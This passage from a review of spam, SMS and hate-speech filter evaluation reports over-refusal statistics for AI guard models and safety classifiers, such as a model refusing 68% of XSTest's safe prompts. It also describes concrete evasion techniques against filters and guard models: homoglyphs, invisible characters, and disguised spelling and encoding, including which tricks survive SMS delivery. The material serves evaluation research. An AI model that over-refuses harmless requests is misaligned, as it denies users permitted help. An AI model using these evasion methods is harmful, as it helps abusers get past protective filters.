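Of the 24 private miss rates, 23 are higher than the same filter's public rate. Choosing filters by their public scores exaggerates this gap, and individual rates are rough because 0.1% of S. B.'s ham is only six messages. But the gap remains with all 16 filters included. The median filter ranked the spam message below the ham message in 0.3% of random spam-ham pairs on the public corpus, and in 0.6%, 0.7% and 2.2% of pairs on the private mailboxes.

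Part of the reason is that S. B. and T. M. received little spam, and these filters learn as they go. When the organisers removed three quarters of the spam from the public corpus, the miss rate of one version of dbacl rose from 0.9% to 4.3%. A corpus with an unusually large share of spam can therefore make a learning filter look better at catching it.

Testing on private mail also exposed a bug in SpamGuru, which failed on every message larger than 100 kilobytes. It ranked fourth of the 16 by AUC on the public corpus but thirteenth on Mr. X's mail, probably because that mailbox contained more large messages.

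Mailbox owners can also say which errors matter. The compression model lost ten of S. B.'s 6,231 legitimate messages, none of them personal or from a frequent correspondent. SpamGuru lost 98, including 28 personal messages and 13 from frequent correspondents.

A mailbox owner's ordinary feedback is not accurate enough to serve as the gold standard. Mr. X had reported mistakes to his spam filter during normal use, yet 421 spam messages were still labeled as ham. Measured against those labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to flag 4.5% of his legitimate mail.

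Lynam (2009), in *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement*, concluded that the differences between public and private mail did not substantially confound evaluation, and that public corpora were therefore valid research tools. The results support this for separating strong filters from weak ones, but much less for estimating error rates. Three mailboxes are also a small sample of private mail, and nearly half of S. B.'s ham came from four mailing lists.

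### The CEAS live challenge

TREC barred filters from using the network, so they could not consult blacklists of known spam senders. Such lookups are hard to include in a test that replays old mail, because a blacklist may have changed since the message arrived. The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) therefore organised tests on live mail. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes the plan for that year's test, in which filters would compete for 24 hours on live spam and ham.

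According to KDnuggets' *CEAS 2008 Spam Filtering Challenge* (2008), the two tasks in the 2008 challenge were to filter a live stream delivered by standard mail protocols and to filter private collections with the TREC software. Cormack and Kołcz explain that the purpose was to compare laboratory tests with live use. The organisers saved the live stream as one laboratory corpus and made another from mail delivered to a large provider's clients.

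They scored filters by AUC and by the logistic average misclassification rate (LAM), which combines the false positive rate p and the false negative rate n:

logit(LAM) = [logit(p) + logit(n)] / 2, where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

Halving the odds of either error improves LAM equally. On TREC's public corpus, Bogofilter flagged 0.01% of ham and missed 10.47% of spam, for a LAM of 0.30%. The compression model flagged 0.23% and missed 0.95%, for a worse LAM of 0.47%. Someone who gets little important mail might still prefer the second filter.

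*OSBF-Lua is still the best spam filter in the world* (2008) reports that OSBF-Lua, an open-source filter, won the 2008 live challenge on both measures. The challenge tested filters on current spam, but the spammers had no particular reason to write messages that would evade the competing filters. It was therefore a better test of daily performance than of resistance to someone targeting one filter.

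### Phone apps, web services and open models

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Muhammad Salman and colleagues tested currently available products on ordinary and altered spam. The messages date from 2012 to 2024 and come from the merged collection of about 67,000 texts mentioned earlier. The researchers tried 33 spam classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and got 11 to run. They also tested three phone apps and three web services, and trained their own classifiers.

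Half of the 10,000 test messages were spam. The researchers sent the text directly to the web services. To test the apps, they sent messages from one phone to others and recorded by hand whether the app marked each one as spam.

| Filter | Type | Spam missed | Ham flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| satish860 | Best of the 11 open models | 9.44% | 0.64% |
| Mezo | Android app | 8.01% | 4.09% |
| VeroSMS | iPhone app | 23.65% | 13.02% |
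| SMS Shield | iPhone app | 27.39% | 7.86% |
| Plino | Web service | 16.58% | 64.96% |
| OOPSpam | Web service | 68.75% | 0.53% |
| SpamHunter | Web service | 85.44% | 7.94% |
| BERT | Trained by the researchers | 1.06% | 0.30% |

The study's text gives lower error rates for several products, such as a miss rate of 35.79% for OOPSpam. These appear to be errors as a share of all messages, because each web service's two lower rates add up to almost exactly its overall error rate.

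The web services did badly partly because their makers designed them for email or general text. SpamHunter (which shares its name with the program that collected spam reports from Twitter) caught only 15% of the spam. BERT had the advantage of training on other messages from the same collection. Salman and colleagues also tried it on 913 fraudulent messages from Smishtank, a separate collection published in 2024, and it caught 910. This is good evidence that BERT recognises recent scams, but Smishtank contains no ham, so the test couldn't measure how often BERT wrongly flags legitimate messages.

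Some of the misses on unaltered spam may be disagreements about labels. Promotions made up more than half of a sample of 200 spam messages that the open models missed by majority vote. The study counts any unsolicited message as spam, but as with the Enron mail, the text alone often doesn't show whether a message was unsolicited.

The stated class sizes, 40,837 ham and 26,181 spam, add up to 67,018, eight more than the stated total of 67,010. The training set of 57,018 messages fits the larger figure, so this looks like a harmless slip. The balanced test set matters more, because if only 5% of messages were spam, Mezo's error rates would mean that 46% of the messages it flagged were legitimate.

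### Which altered messages survive delivery

Salman and colleagues altered spam in nine ways. Six of the changes were visible, such as adding a space inside a word, swapping two letters or replacing "o" with "0". These changes affected only common spam words and left links, email addresses and phone numbers intact, so a reader could still respond to the message.

The other three are hard or impossible to see. One inserts characters that take up no space on the screen. Another uses homoglyphs, lookalike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The third adds control characters that make the phone display text in a different order from the order a program reads it in.

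A classifier can fail on such a message in the laboratory even if nobody could send it to a phone. To test whether these messages could be delivered, the researchers sent ten of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone, using both SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Messages with invisible characters or homoglyphs arrived intact and looked right. The reordering attack failed because the sending app corrupted the control character as the user composed the message.

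Reordering was the most damaging of the nine attacks on all three apps, and Mezo caught only 31.7% of the reordered messages, but these messages failed the delivery check. Without that check, reordering would have counted as the apps' worst weakness. (The researchers still report the scores to allow comparison with earlier work.) The failure happened in one phone's messaging app, so a spammer using bulk-sending software might not have the same problem. All the messages came from one SIM card in one country, so the successful deliveries don't show what other networks would let through.

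The deliverable attacks were damaging enough.

| Filter | Unaltered spam caught | With added spaces | With invisible characters | With homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| satish860 | 96.4% | 51.0% | 88.3% | 36.0% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 41.3% |

Mezo led the other apps by ten points on the original messages but had no lead on the altered ones. A spammer can choose the alteration that works best, so Mezo's worst-case miss rate on these messages is at least 58.8%.

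The study's exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The altered messages supposedly came from 300 spam messages drawn at random from the test set, but one open model, maria_roberta, caught 68% of the spam in the full test set and 99.7% of the sample before it was altered. That difference is far too large to be chance. Some of the study's other percentages, such as 99.74%, are impossible with 300 messages but fit 392. The drops within each row are more trustworthy than comparisons with the full test set, and most are too large for such errors to explain.

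### Attacks left out of training

Adversarial training usually works well against attacks included in the training data. To test whether it also helps against new ones, Salman and colleagues trained one version of BERT on all nine kinds of alteration and another on only two, inserted letters and invisible characters.

| Alteration left out | No adversarial training | Trained on two other kinds | Trained on all kinds |
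|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Lookalike symbols | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Reordered text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

(Four of the figures in the middle column follow from the printed gaps between the two trained versions.)

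The researchers conclude that robustness carries over almost completely to similar alterations and much less well to homoglyphs. The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because BERT already caught at least 94% of the messages with visible changes, which left little room for improvement. Only homoglyphs had badly fooled the original classifier. Training on two other kinds of alteration closed about two thirds of that gap, which is substantial progress against an unseen attack, but one message in five still got through. Converting lookalike letters to ordinary ones before classification might be a simpler remedy, but the study did not test it.

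Test messages may also have leaked into training. In describing their method, the researchers say they altered 10% of the test set's spam and added it to the training data. They don't mention removing the originals from the test set, so on this account BERT was scored on messages whose altered copies it had trained on. Later, they say instead that the examples came from the training set. For the version trained on two kinds, they explicitly rule out training on any messages they later altered for testing.

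Even if the first account is right, leakage can't explain most of the improvement. Only about a tenth of the evaluation messages would have had copies in the training data. If BERT had learned to catch all of those and no other new messages, its score on homoglyphs would have risen from 41% to about 47%, but it rose to 99.5%.

Training on all the alterations raised BERT's false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of messages were spam, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate would rise from about 5% to 14%. The altered training examples were all spam, so BERT may also have learned to treat unusual characters themselves as a sign of spam. It could then flag some ordinary messages from people who mix alphabets. Testing this would require legitimate messages with the same characters.

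Salman and colleagues also combined three classifiers, including the version trained on two kinds of alteration, and flagged a message if any of them did. This raised detection of homoglyph messages to 88.6%, but it also combined the classifiers' false positives, flagging 2.94% of ham. If 5% of messages were spam, more than a third of those flagged would be legitimate. Requiring a majority to agree would avoid many of these false positives, but it caught only 48.6% of the homoglyph messages.

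### An early test of a toxicity service

Outsiders have tested moderation services in a similar way. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini and colleagues submitted abusive comments to Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service run by Jigsaw. Putting a full stop inside an insult, as in "id.iots", could cut a comment's score from about 90% to under 20%. They chose a few examples to demonstrate the weakness, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such changes work in general.

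It is also weak evidence about the service's later versions. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement model that reads characters instead of a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. The paper's tests included deliberately disguised comments. This design should cope better with a stray full stop, but the service's own developers ran the tests, and the results don't show how the model would perform against someone who adapts to it.

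### What outside tests can't see

An outside tester usually sees only whether a message got through. Besides a message's content, mobile operators check where it comes from, whether the sender's name is forged, how many messages the number sends and how similar they are. Salman and colleagues deliberately left out these other checks by using a new SIM card with no sending history and testing only products that classify content, so their results can't show how much spam a network would stop before it reached the phone.

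The new SIM card makes the app results harder to interpret for both spam and legitimate messages. In normal use, a spammer's number may already have a bad reputation, which would help an app that checks for one. Legitimate messages often come from the recipient's contacts, but here they came from the same unknown number as the spam, so an app that trusts contacts would probably raise fewer false alarms in normal use. The new number also loses its clean history once it has sent hundreds of spam messages, so apps may treat later messages in a test differently from earlier ones.

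Limits on message volume can make evasion expensive even when the content filter is weak. Suppose an operator blocks each number after 200 messages, and a new SIM card costs $2. At Mezo's detection rates, about 21 unaltered spam messages per card would get through, at a cost of about 10 cents each. With homoglyphs, about 118 would get through, at under 2 cents each, but a spammer who earns less than a cent per message would still lose money.

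Outside testers also may not know when a filter has been updated. The researchers told the developers about the weaknesses six months before publication and got no reply, so the apps may have changed since the test. A company can retrain a filter or change its threshold without telling anyone, and an outsider who repeats the test and gets a different result can't tell which of these caused it.

An operator, unlike outsiders, can run the content filter on messages that the sender checks have already blocked, and record the verdicts without acting on them. Labelling a sample of those messages would show how much spam only the sender checks stop, and so how much more would reach people if spammers learned to get round those checks.

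## Test cases written to check one ability at a time

Researchers can write test cases that isolate one feature at a time, so that each failure points to a specific weakness. A filter's miss rate on real mail doesn't show why it missed a particular message. A scam email may contain a misspelling, a new link and an unfamiliar topic, and any of these could be the reason.

### Sentences built from templates

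Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and tool that adapts ideas from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as coping with negation or typing errors, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and counts how often the verdict changes.
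- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the tweet's sentiment more positive.

The second and third kinds compare two outputs of the same classifier, so they need no labels. An operator could run them on unlabelled mail, for example by checking that adding a prize offer to a message never lowers its spam score.

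The tester uses templates to write many cases quickly. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces 1,000 sentences from five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to three commercial sentiment classifiers and two neural classifiers trained on film reviews. The table gives their failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
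|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated neutral statement ("This aircraft is not private") | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
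| Random link or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark reviews that contain a negation. Those reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a classifier can get them right without handling the negation correctly. BERT's 84.8% failure rate on negation at the end of a sentence is good evidence that it did this. The evidence that RoBERTa did this is weaker, because it did worst on neutral statements and its training data contained only positive and negative reviews.

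CheckList also helped people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a classifier that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, those given a list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from the list, though each group had only six people.

### HateCheck

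*HateCheck* (2020) applies the same approach to hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that platforms flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the suite includes tests for this.

The researchers started with 59 candidate abilities and kept 29. They dropped those that require context beyond a single English text and those for which people disagree about the right label, such as recognising hateful humour. Of the 29 resulting tests, 18 contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless ones. Each harmless text differs as little as possible from a hateful one (for example, "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants").

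Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases, most of which were built from templates. For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these and every other case from the same templates, leaving 3,728. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.93. This was far higher than for the real tweets and comments described earlier, partly because the researchers had avoided disputed subjects.

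They tested two versions of BERT, one trained on the tweets Davidson and colleagues collected and the other on the Founta dataset. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the share of cases each classified correctly.

| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
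| Plain statement of hatred | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Abuse quoted to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Missing letters | Hateful | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Digits for letters ("sh1t") | Hateful | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

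Perspective recognised nearly all the plain hatred but also flagged 96% of the harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement. SiftNinja did well on negation only because it flagged so little, catching 9% of all the hateful cases. Results on the hateful and harmless tests therefore need to be read together. Overall accuracy is a poor summary, because a classifier that flagged every case would score 68.8%, more than either version of BERT (63.2% and 60.2%).

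The spelling tests are the most relevant to evasion. Perspective caught 68% to 74% of the hateful cases in the three spelling rows of the table, compared with 98.6% on plain statements. The difference is only a rough measure of the misspellings' effect, because the tests don't all use the same underlying sentences.

On held-out tweets, the two versions of BERT had macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 for each class) of only about 70%, so these results don't show that classifiers with high benchmark scores fail such tests. CheckList's version of BERT, which was 92.7% accurate on its film-review benchmark, is a better example of that. HateCheck helps explain a mediocre score by showing that these classifiers often flag any sentence containing a hateful phrase.

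There is also less evidence than the number of cases suggests. The 133 negated statements appear to be 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. But the repetition makes it possible to compare results on sentences that differ only in the group they name. On these sentences, the BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets was 35% accurate for women and 69% to 74% accurate for the other six groups.

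*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten more languages. It omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, and it adapts the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that Multilingual HateCheck has 36,582 cases, written by native speakers. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages with few labelled datasets. Translating the test cases is not enough, because the ways to disguise a word depend on the writing system. Chinese characters, for example, have no letters to drop or swap.

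### Contrast sets and consistency

Templates produce short, simple sentences that may not resemble real messages. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose starting from an existing test set instead:

1. Experts on the dataset list the abilities it is meant to test.
2. They draw texts from its test set.
3. They make small edits to each text, usually so that the correct label changes.
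4. They group each text with its edited versions. This group is a contrast set.

In one edited film review, a film that "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" becomes one that "creates a deep connection". The experts don't look at any classifier's predictions while editing, because doing so would bias the test towards that classifier's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take about 17 to 50 hours.

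A classifier's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it classifies every member correctly. A classifier that is 90% accurate on 200 texts, grouped into 100 pairs, makes 20 errors.

| How the errors fall | Pairs with an error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Two errors in each affected pair | 10 | 90% |
| Independently of one another | 19 on average | 81% (0.9 × 0.9) |
| One error in each affected pair | 20 | 80% |

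If each set has k texts and a classifier's accuracy is a, its consistency is at most a and at least 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that is negative. With five texts per set, a classifier with 90% accuracy can have a consistency as low as 50%. Consistency figures are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

When the two versions in a pair have opposite labels, a classifier that gets exactly one wrong has given both the same verdict. This seems to be what happened with the film reviews. BERT was 93.8% accurate on original reviews and 84.2% accurate on edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. If it never got both versions of a review wrong, consistency would be 78.0% (93.8 + 84.2 − 100), which matches apart from a small difference in rounding or in the reviews used. BERT apparently kept its verdict in about a fifth of the pairs, although the edit had reversed the opinion. The edited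 reviews weren't much harder for people, who were 94.3% accurate on originals and 93.9% on edited versions.

Contrast sets could expose source shortcuts in email datasets. Suppose an expert turned a phishing email into a legitimate notice by correcting its link and removing its request for a password, but left its headers and layout unchanged. A classifier that relied only on signs of which archive an email came from would label both versions the same. It would get one version of each such pair wrong, so its consistency would be zero however high its score on the original benchmark.

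But high consistency on contrast sets is not evidence of resistance to evasion. Gardner and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are almost the opposite of contrast sets. A contrast set tests whether the classifier's verdict changes when the correct label does, while an evader needs the verdict to change when the correct label stays the same. A filter could classify every pair of phishing emails and legitimate notices correctly and still miss one of those phishing emails rewritten with lookalike letters.

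### Training on edited texts

Edited texts can also serve as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers $0.65 per text to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers call the edited reviews counterfactual because each one shows how a review might have read if its author had held the opposite opinion.

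The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a support vector machine that uses word counts.

| Training reviews | Word counts, original reviews | Word counts, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

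The word-count classifier did no better than guessing on edited reviews until it had trained on some. It had learned, for example, that "horror" suggests a bad review and "romantic" a good one. Workers leave "horror" in place when they reverse a review's verdict, so the word is equally common in both classes once the original and edited reviews are combined, and a naive Bayes filter trained on them would give it no weight.

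Training on edited reviews also improved BERT's accuracy on texts from other sources. When edited reviews replaced some of the originals in a training set of 3,400, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

Later studies didn't always find this benefit. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman studied a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, and tested it on sentences from other sources. It did better than a version trained on only the 1,700 original examples, but no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited examples. On a test of negation, it did worse than both. Because an edited text repeats most of its original, the edited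 training set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word phrases as the unedited set of 8,300.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that BERT's average accuracy on new sources rose from 54.3% to 63.5% on the same task. But it compares the edited data with the smaller starting set, so the extra data could explain the gain.

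Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest another reason for the mixed results. Editing leads a classifier to ignore every word the editors leave unchanged, including words that are real evidence. Suppose editors turn scams into legitimate messages by replacing only the link. "Final warning" then appears equally often in both classes, so a word-count filter stops using it. The filter may miss a scam that gives a phone number instead of a link, even though a filter trained on ordinary mail would have caught it.

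Their experiments partly support this explanation. On the sentence task, training on examples that editors had changed only by inserting words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. But on a question-answering task, training on replaced words improved results for every kind of edit tested. Accuracy on new sources rose with the variety of edits in the training data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues similarly found that larger, looser edits by a language model sometimes worked better than people's minimal ones.

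Edited training data can have another drawback for abuse filters. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with and without edited texts to detect hate speech. They tested both versions on HateCheck and on real tweets that mention groups such as women or immigrants.

| Test texts | Training data | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
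|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Original only | 24% | 35% |
| HateCheck | Half edited | 8% | 13% |
| Real tweets | Original only | 36% | 44% |
| Real tweets | Half edited | 43% | 24% |

Training on the edited data reduced both misses and false positives on HateCheck, but on real tweets it reduced misses and increased false positives. Sen and colleagues suggest that editors often turn a hateful text into a harmless one by changing the name of the group, which teaches a classifier to treat such names as evidence of hate. Some of the change on tweets could also come from a shift in the threshold, which could be checked by comparing the classifiers at equal false positive rates. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on HateCheck alone would have wrongly expected fewer false positives on real tweets.

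### Paired requests that expose excessive blocking

A guard model can do well on a test of harmful requests by flagging anything that looks suspicious. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) checks for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). A system that reacts to the word "kill" will wrongly refuse to answer it.

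Testing a system on both safe and unsafe prompts can greatly change how good it looks. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with a built-in safety classifier that refused 99.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones. With the classifier manually set to "safe", the model answered 95.2% of the safe prompts but refused only 39.0% of the unsafe ones. Neither setting is satisfactory, although each would look excellent if tested only on the kind of prompt it handles well. Few harmless requests in ordinary traffic look as suspicious as XSTest's safe prompts, so the 68% refusal rate on those prompts does not estimate how often the model would refuse harmless requests there.

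Other systems do much better. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 92.9% on XSTest for a small guard model, higher than the scores of two much larger versions of Llama Guard. If that F1 is for the unsafe class, the model flagged at most 12% of the safe prompts. It was trained on WildGuardMix, which includes harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so suitable examples may make this kind of over-blocking fairly easy to reduce. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) says XSTest may be getting easier for the best models.

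Some of its labels are also open to dispute. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of privacy questions, where the right answer can depend on whether the information is already public.

Newer tests use more prompts and more languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses XSTest and two sets from OR-Bench in English and five other languages. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that seem toxic. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 1,539 pairs, each with one request that a language model should refuse and one that it should answer, and reports the two refusal rates separately. This is better than a single accuracy figure, but it doesn't show how often a model handles both requests in a pair correctly. A model that refuses 90% of the requests it should refuse and 10% of those it should answer could get both right in 80% to 90% of pairs. Reporting that percentage as well would show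 how often the model tells the two requests apart.

Pairs of harmful and harmless requests are particularly useful for testing disguised requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of added training data and one change to the training objective, made to improve a guard model's detection of harmful requests hidden by unusual spelling or encoding. When the model caught more of these requests, it usually also flagged more harmless requests with the same kinds of disguise, and changes that reduced these false alarms made it miss more harmful requests. A test with only harmful requests would have made some of the changes look like pure gains in robustness.

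The finished model flagged 26.8% of harmless texts and missed 15.6% of harmful ones across its developers' tests. Of the 35 guard models in the comparison, 25 flagged fewer harmless texts than it did, and 8 missed fewer harmful ones. The developers ran each model only once, so small differences in rank mean little.

### Failures that nobody thought to test

Gardner et al. and Röttger et al. both warn that their tests can reveal a weakness but can't establish a general strength. A filter that passes all 19 of HateCheck's negated sentences may still fail on another one. Passing also doesn't put a statistical limit on the filter's failure rate, because Röttger et al. chose HateCheck's sentences, which average under nine words, rather than sampling them at random.

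A pass is even less informative if the developer has trained on similar cases. Röttger and colleagues suggest using failed tests to decide what training data to add, which is a sensible way to repair a classifier. But the same suite can't then show whether the classifier has learned to handle negation or only HateCheck's way of phrasing it. Testing that requires new sentences that the developer hasn't seen.

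Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems. Its tests check abilities that the tester has listed, and an attacker can look for one that the tester left out. HateCheck's five spelling tests, for example, use only ordinary keyboard characters, not the homoglyphs (lookalike letters) that got most of the spam texts past BERT in Salman and colleagues' study. Anyone who knows about homoglyphs could add a test for them in minutes, but the suite won't include a trick that only spammers know.

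## Test sets collected from people trying to evade a filter

Testers can look for tricks they haven't thought of by paying writers to fool a classifier, searching real posts for disguised words, or inviting the public to attack a working system.

### Writing against the current model

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a website that collects test texts in rounds:

1. People write texts that they hope the current classifier will get wrong, and see its verdict on each one at once.
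2. Other people check the labels of the texts that fooled it.
3. Developers train a new classifier on the old data and the new texts.
4. The writers start again with the new classifier as their target.

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues used this method for hate speech, one of the website's first four tasks. They trained their first target classifier, a version of RoBERTa, on about 469,000 texts from 11 public datasets. Over the next four months, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. The annotators tried to write hateful texts that the classifier would pass and harmless ones that it would flag.

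In the first round, the annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, they received a list of known weaknesses, such as misspellings and hate phrased in positive words. For the last two, they looked for real hateful posts and wrote substantially altered versions. From the second round on, half of the texts were copies of other texts with small edits that reversed the label, as in a contrast set.

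| Round | Texts | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the two kinds of error, but its printed table fits the totals. *Dynabench* gives an overall error rate of 43.9% for the same number of texts, compared with 36.6% here, and doesn't explain the difference.)

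The overall error rate halved, but someone posting abuse cares only about the share of hateful texts missed, and that share did not fall after the second round. Even the early drop is hard to interpret. Annotators wrote half of the later material by editing texts without seeing the classifier's predictions, so that half was less closely aimed at the classifier's weaknesses. But they were also getting better at fooling classifiers, which would have raised the error rate.

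Scoring different classifiers on the same texts gives a clearer comparison. Vidgen and colleagues held out a tenth of each round for testing. On the fourth round's held-out texts, the first target classifier had a macro F1 of 60.9, and the last, trained on the three earlier rounds, had 76.0. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. Some of that gain may come from similar material, because the list of weaknesses given to annotators covered many of the same abilities as HateCheck, and 21 texts matched HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation.

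With so few writers, a classifier can also learn their habits. In the second round, scores dropped substantially when the researchers tested on annotators whose texts were not in the training data. They therefore took about half of each test set from such annotators. They also banned fill-in-the-blank sentences, which some annotators had used to cover many groups quickly.

### Whether such a test is fair to its target

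A test set made up of one classifier's mistakes can make a less accurate classifier look better than the first. Suppose filter A misclassifies 100 of 1,000 texts, and filter B misclassifies 200, including 60 that A also misclassifies. On a test set of A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 40%.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that building a test from examples that fool a target model rewards developers for making models whose errors are different from the target's, not fewer. It also objects that the method leaves out whatever the target already does well. If the target can read misspelled words, few misspellings will fool it, so few will enter the test. A new filter that can't read them could then get a high score.

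Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a related method that removes the easy texts from an existing dataset. A program trains simple classifiers on one language model's internal representations of the texts and discards the texts that most of the classifiers get right. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 language models in turn, on four datasets about sentence meaning and common sense, and scored all 18 models on the remaining texts.

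Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and nearly every model ranked several places lower when it was the one used. Some of these changes in rank were probably noise, since scores on the hardest tests were close together. On the two datasets with individual annotators' labels, the texts left after filtering were also those on which annotators agreed least.

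There is less evidence on texts that people write to fool a model. Phang and colleagues examined ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs collected in three rounds. In the last two rounds, writers tried to fool versions of RoBERTa. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, and RoBERTa scored markedly below chance.

The hate-speech results show the same pattern. The first target had a macro F1 of 44.8 on the held-out texts from its own round, but 54 to 66 on those from the other three. The first round's texts weren't unusually hard in general, since classifiers trained on only one of the later rounds scored 72 to 81 on them without having seen them either. Those classifiers had learned from many of the same annotators, which may explain part of their lead over the first target, but not why the first target scored lowest on its own round.

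Kiela and colleagues accept that the data may depend too heavily on the target, and suggest using several models of different designs. The different designs are essential, because ANLI's later rounds already used a group of models that were all versions of RoBERTa. But a text that has to fool every model in a varied group is harder to write, and the filtering of AdvGLUE suggests that such texts are more likely to have a wrong label. Kiela and colleagues also concede that a group can't include models that nobody has built yet.

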